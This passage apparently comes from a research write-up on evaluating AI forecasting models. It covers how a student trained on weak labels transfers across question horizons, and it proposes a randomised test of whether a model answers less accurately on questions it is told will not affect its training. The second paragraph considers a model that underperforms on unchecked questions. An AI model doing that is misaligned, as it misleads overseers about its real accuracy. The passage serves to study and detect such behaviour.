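Researchers can measure transfer by training on one kind of question and testing on another that also resolves. Suppose that, on one-year questions, the prompted model scores 0.210, a student trained on weak labels for 30-day questions scores 0.200, and a student trained on labels for one-year questions scores 0.190. Half the gain has carried over. Repeating this at 90 days, one year and, with dated models, five years would show how quickly the benefit fades. The same design works for transfer between subjects and between question types, such as from ordinary questions to causal ones in Freeciv.

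None of these experiments removes the difference between questions that someone will check and questions that nobody will. To test whether that difference affects the model's answers, researchers could randomly split a set of questions in half, tell the model truthfully which half will affect its training, and score both. If the model is clearly less accurate on the half that doesn't affect its training, its record on resolved questions is a poor guide to how it answers the rest. Equal accuracy would be reassuring only if the model believed what it was told.
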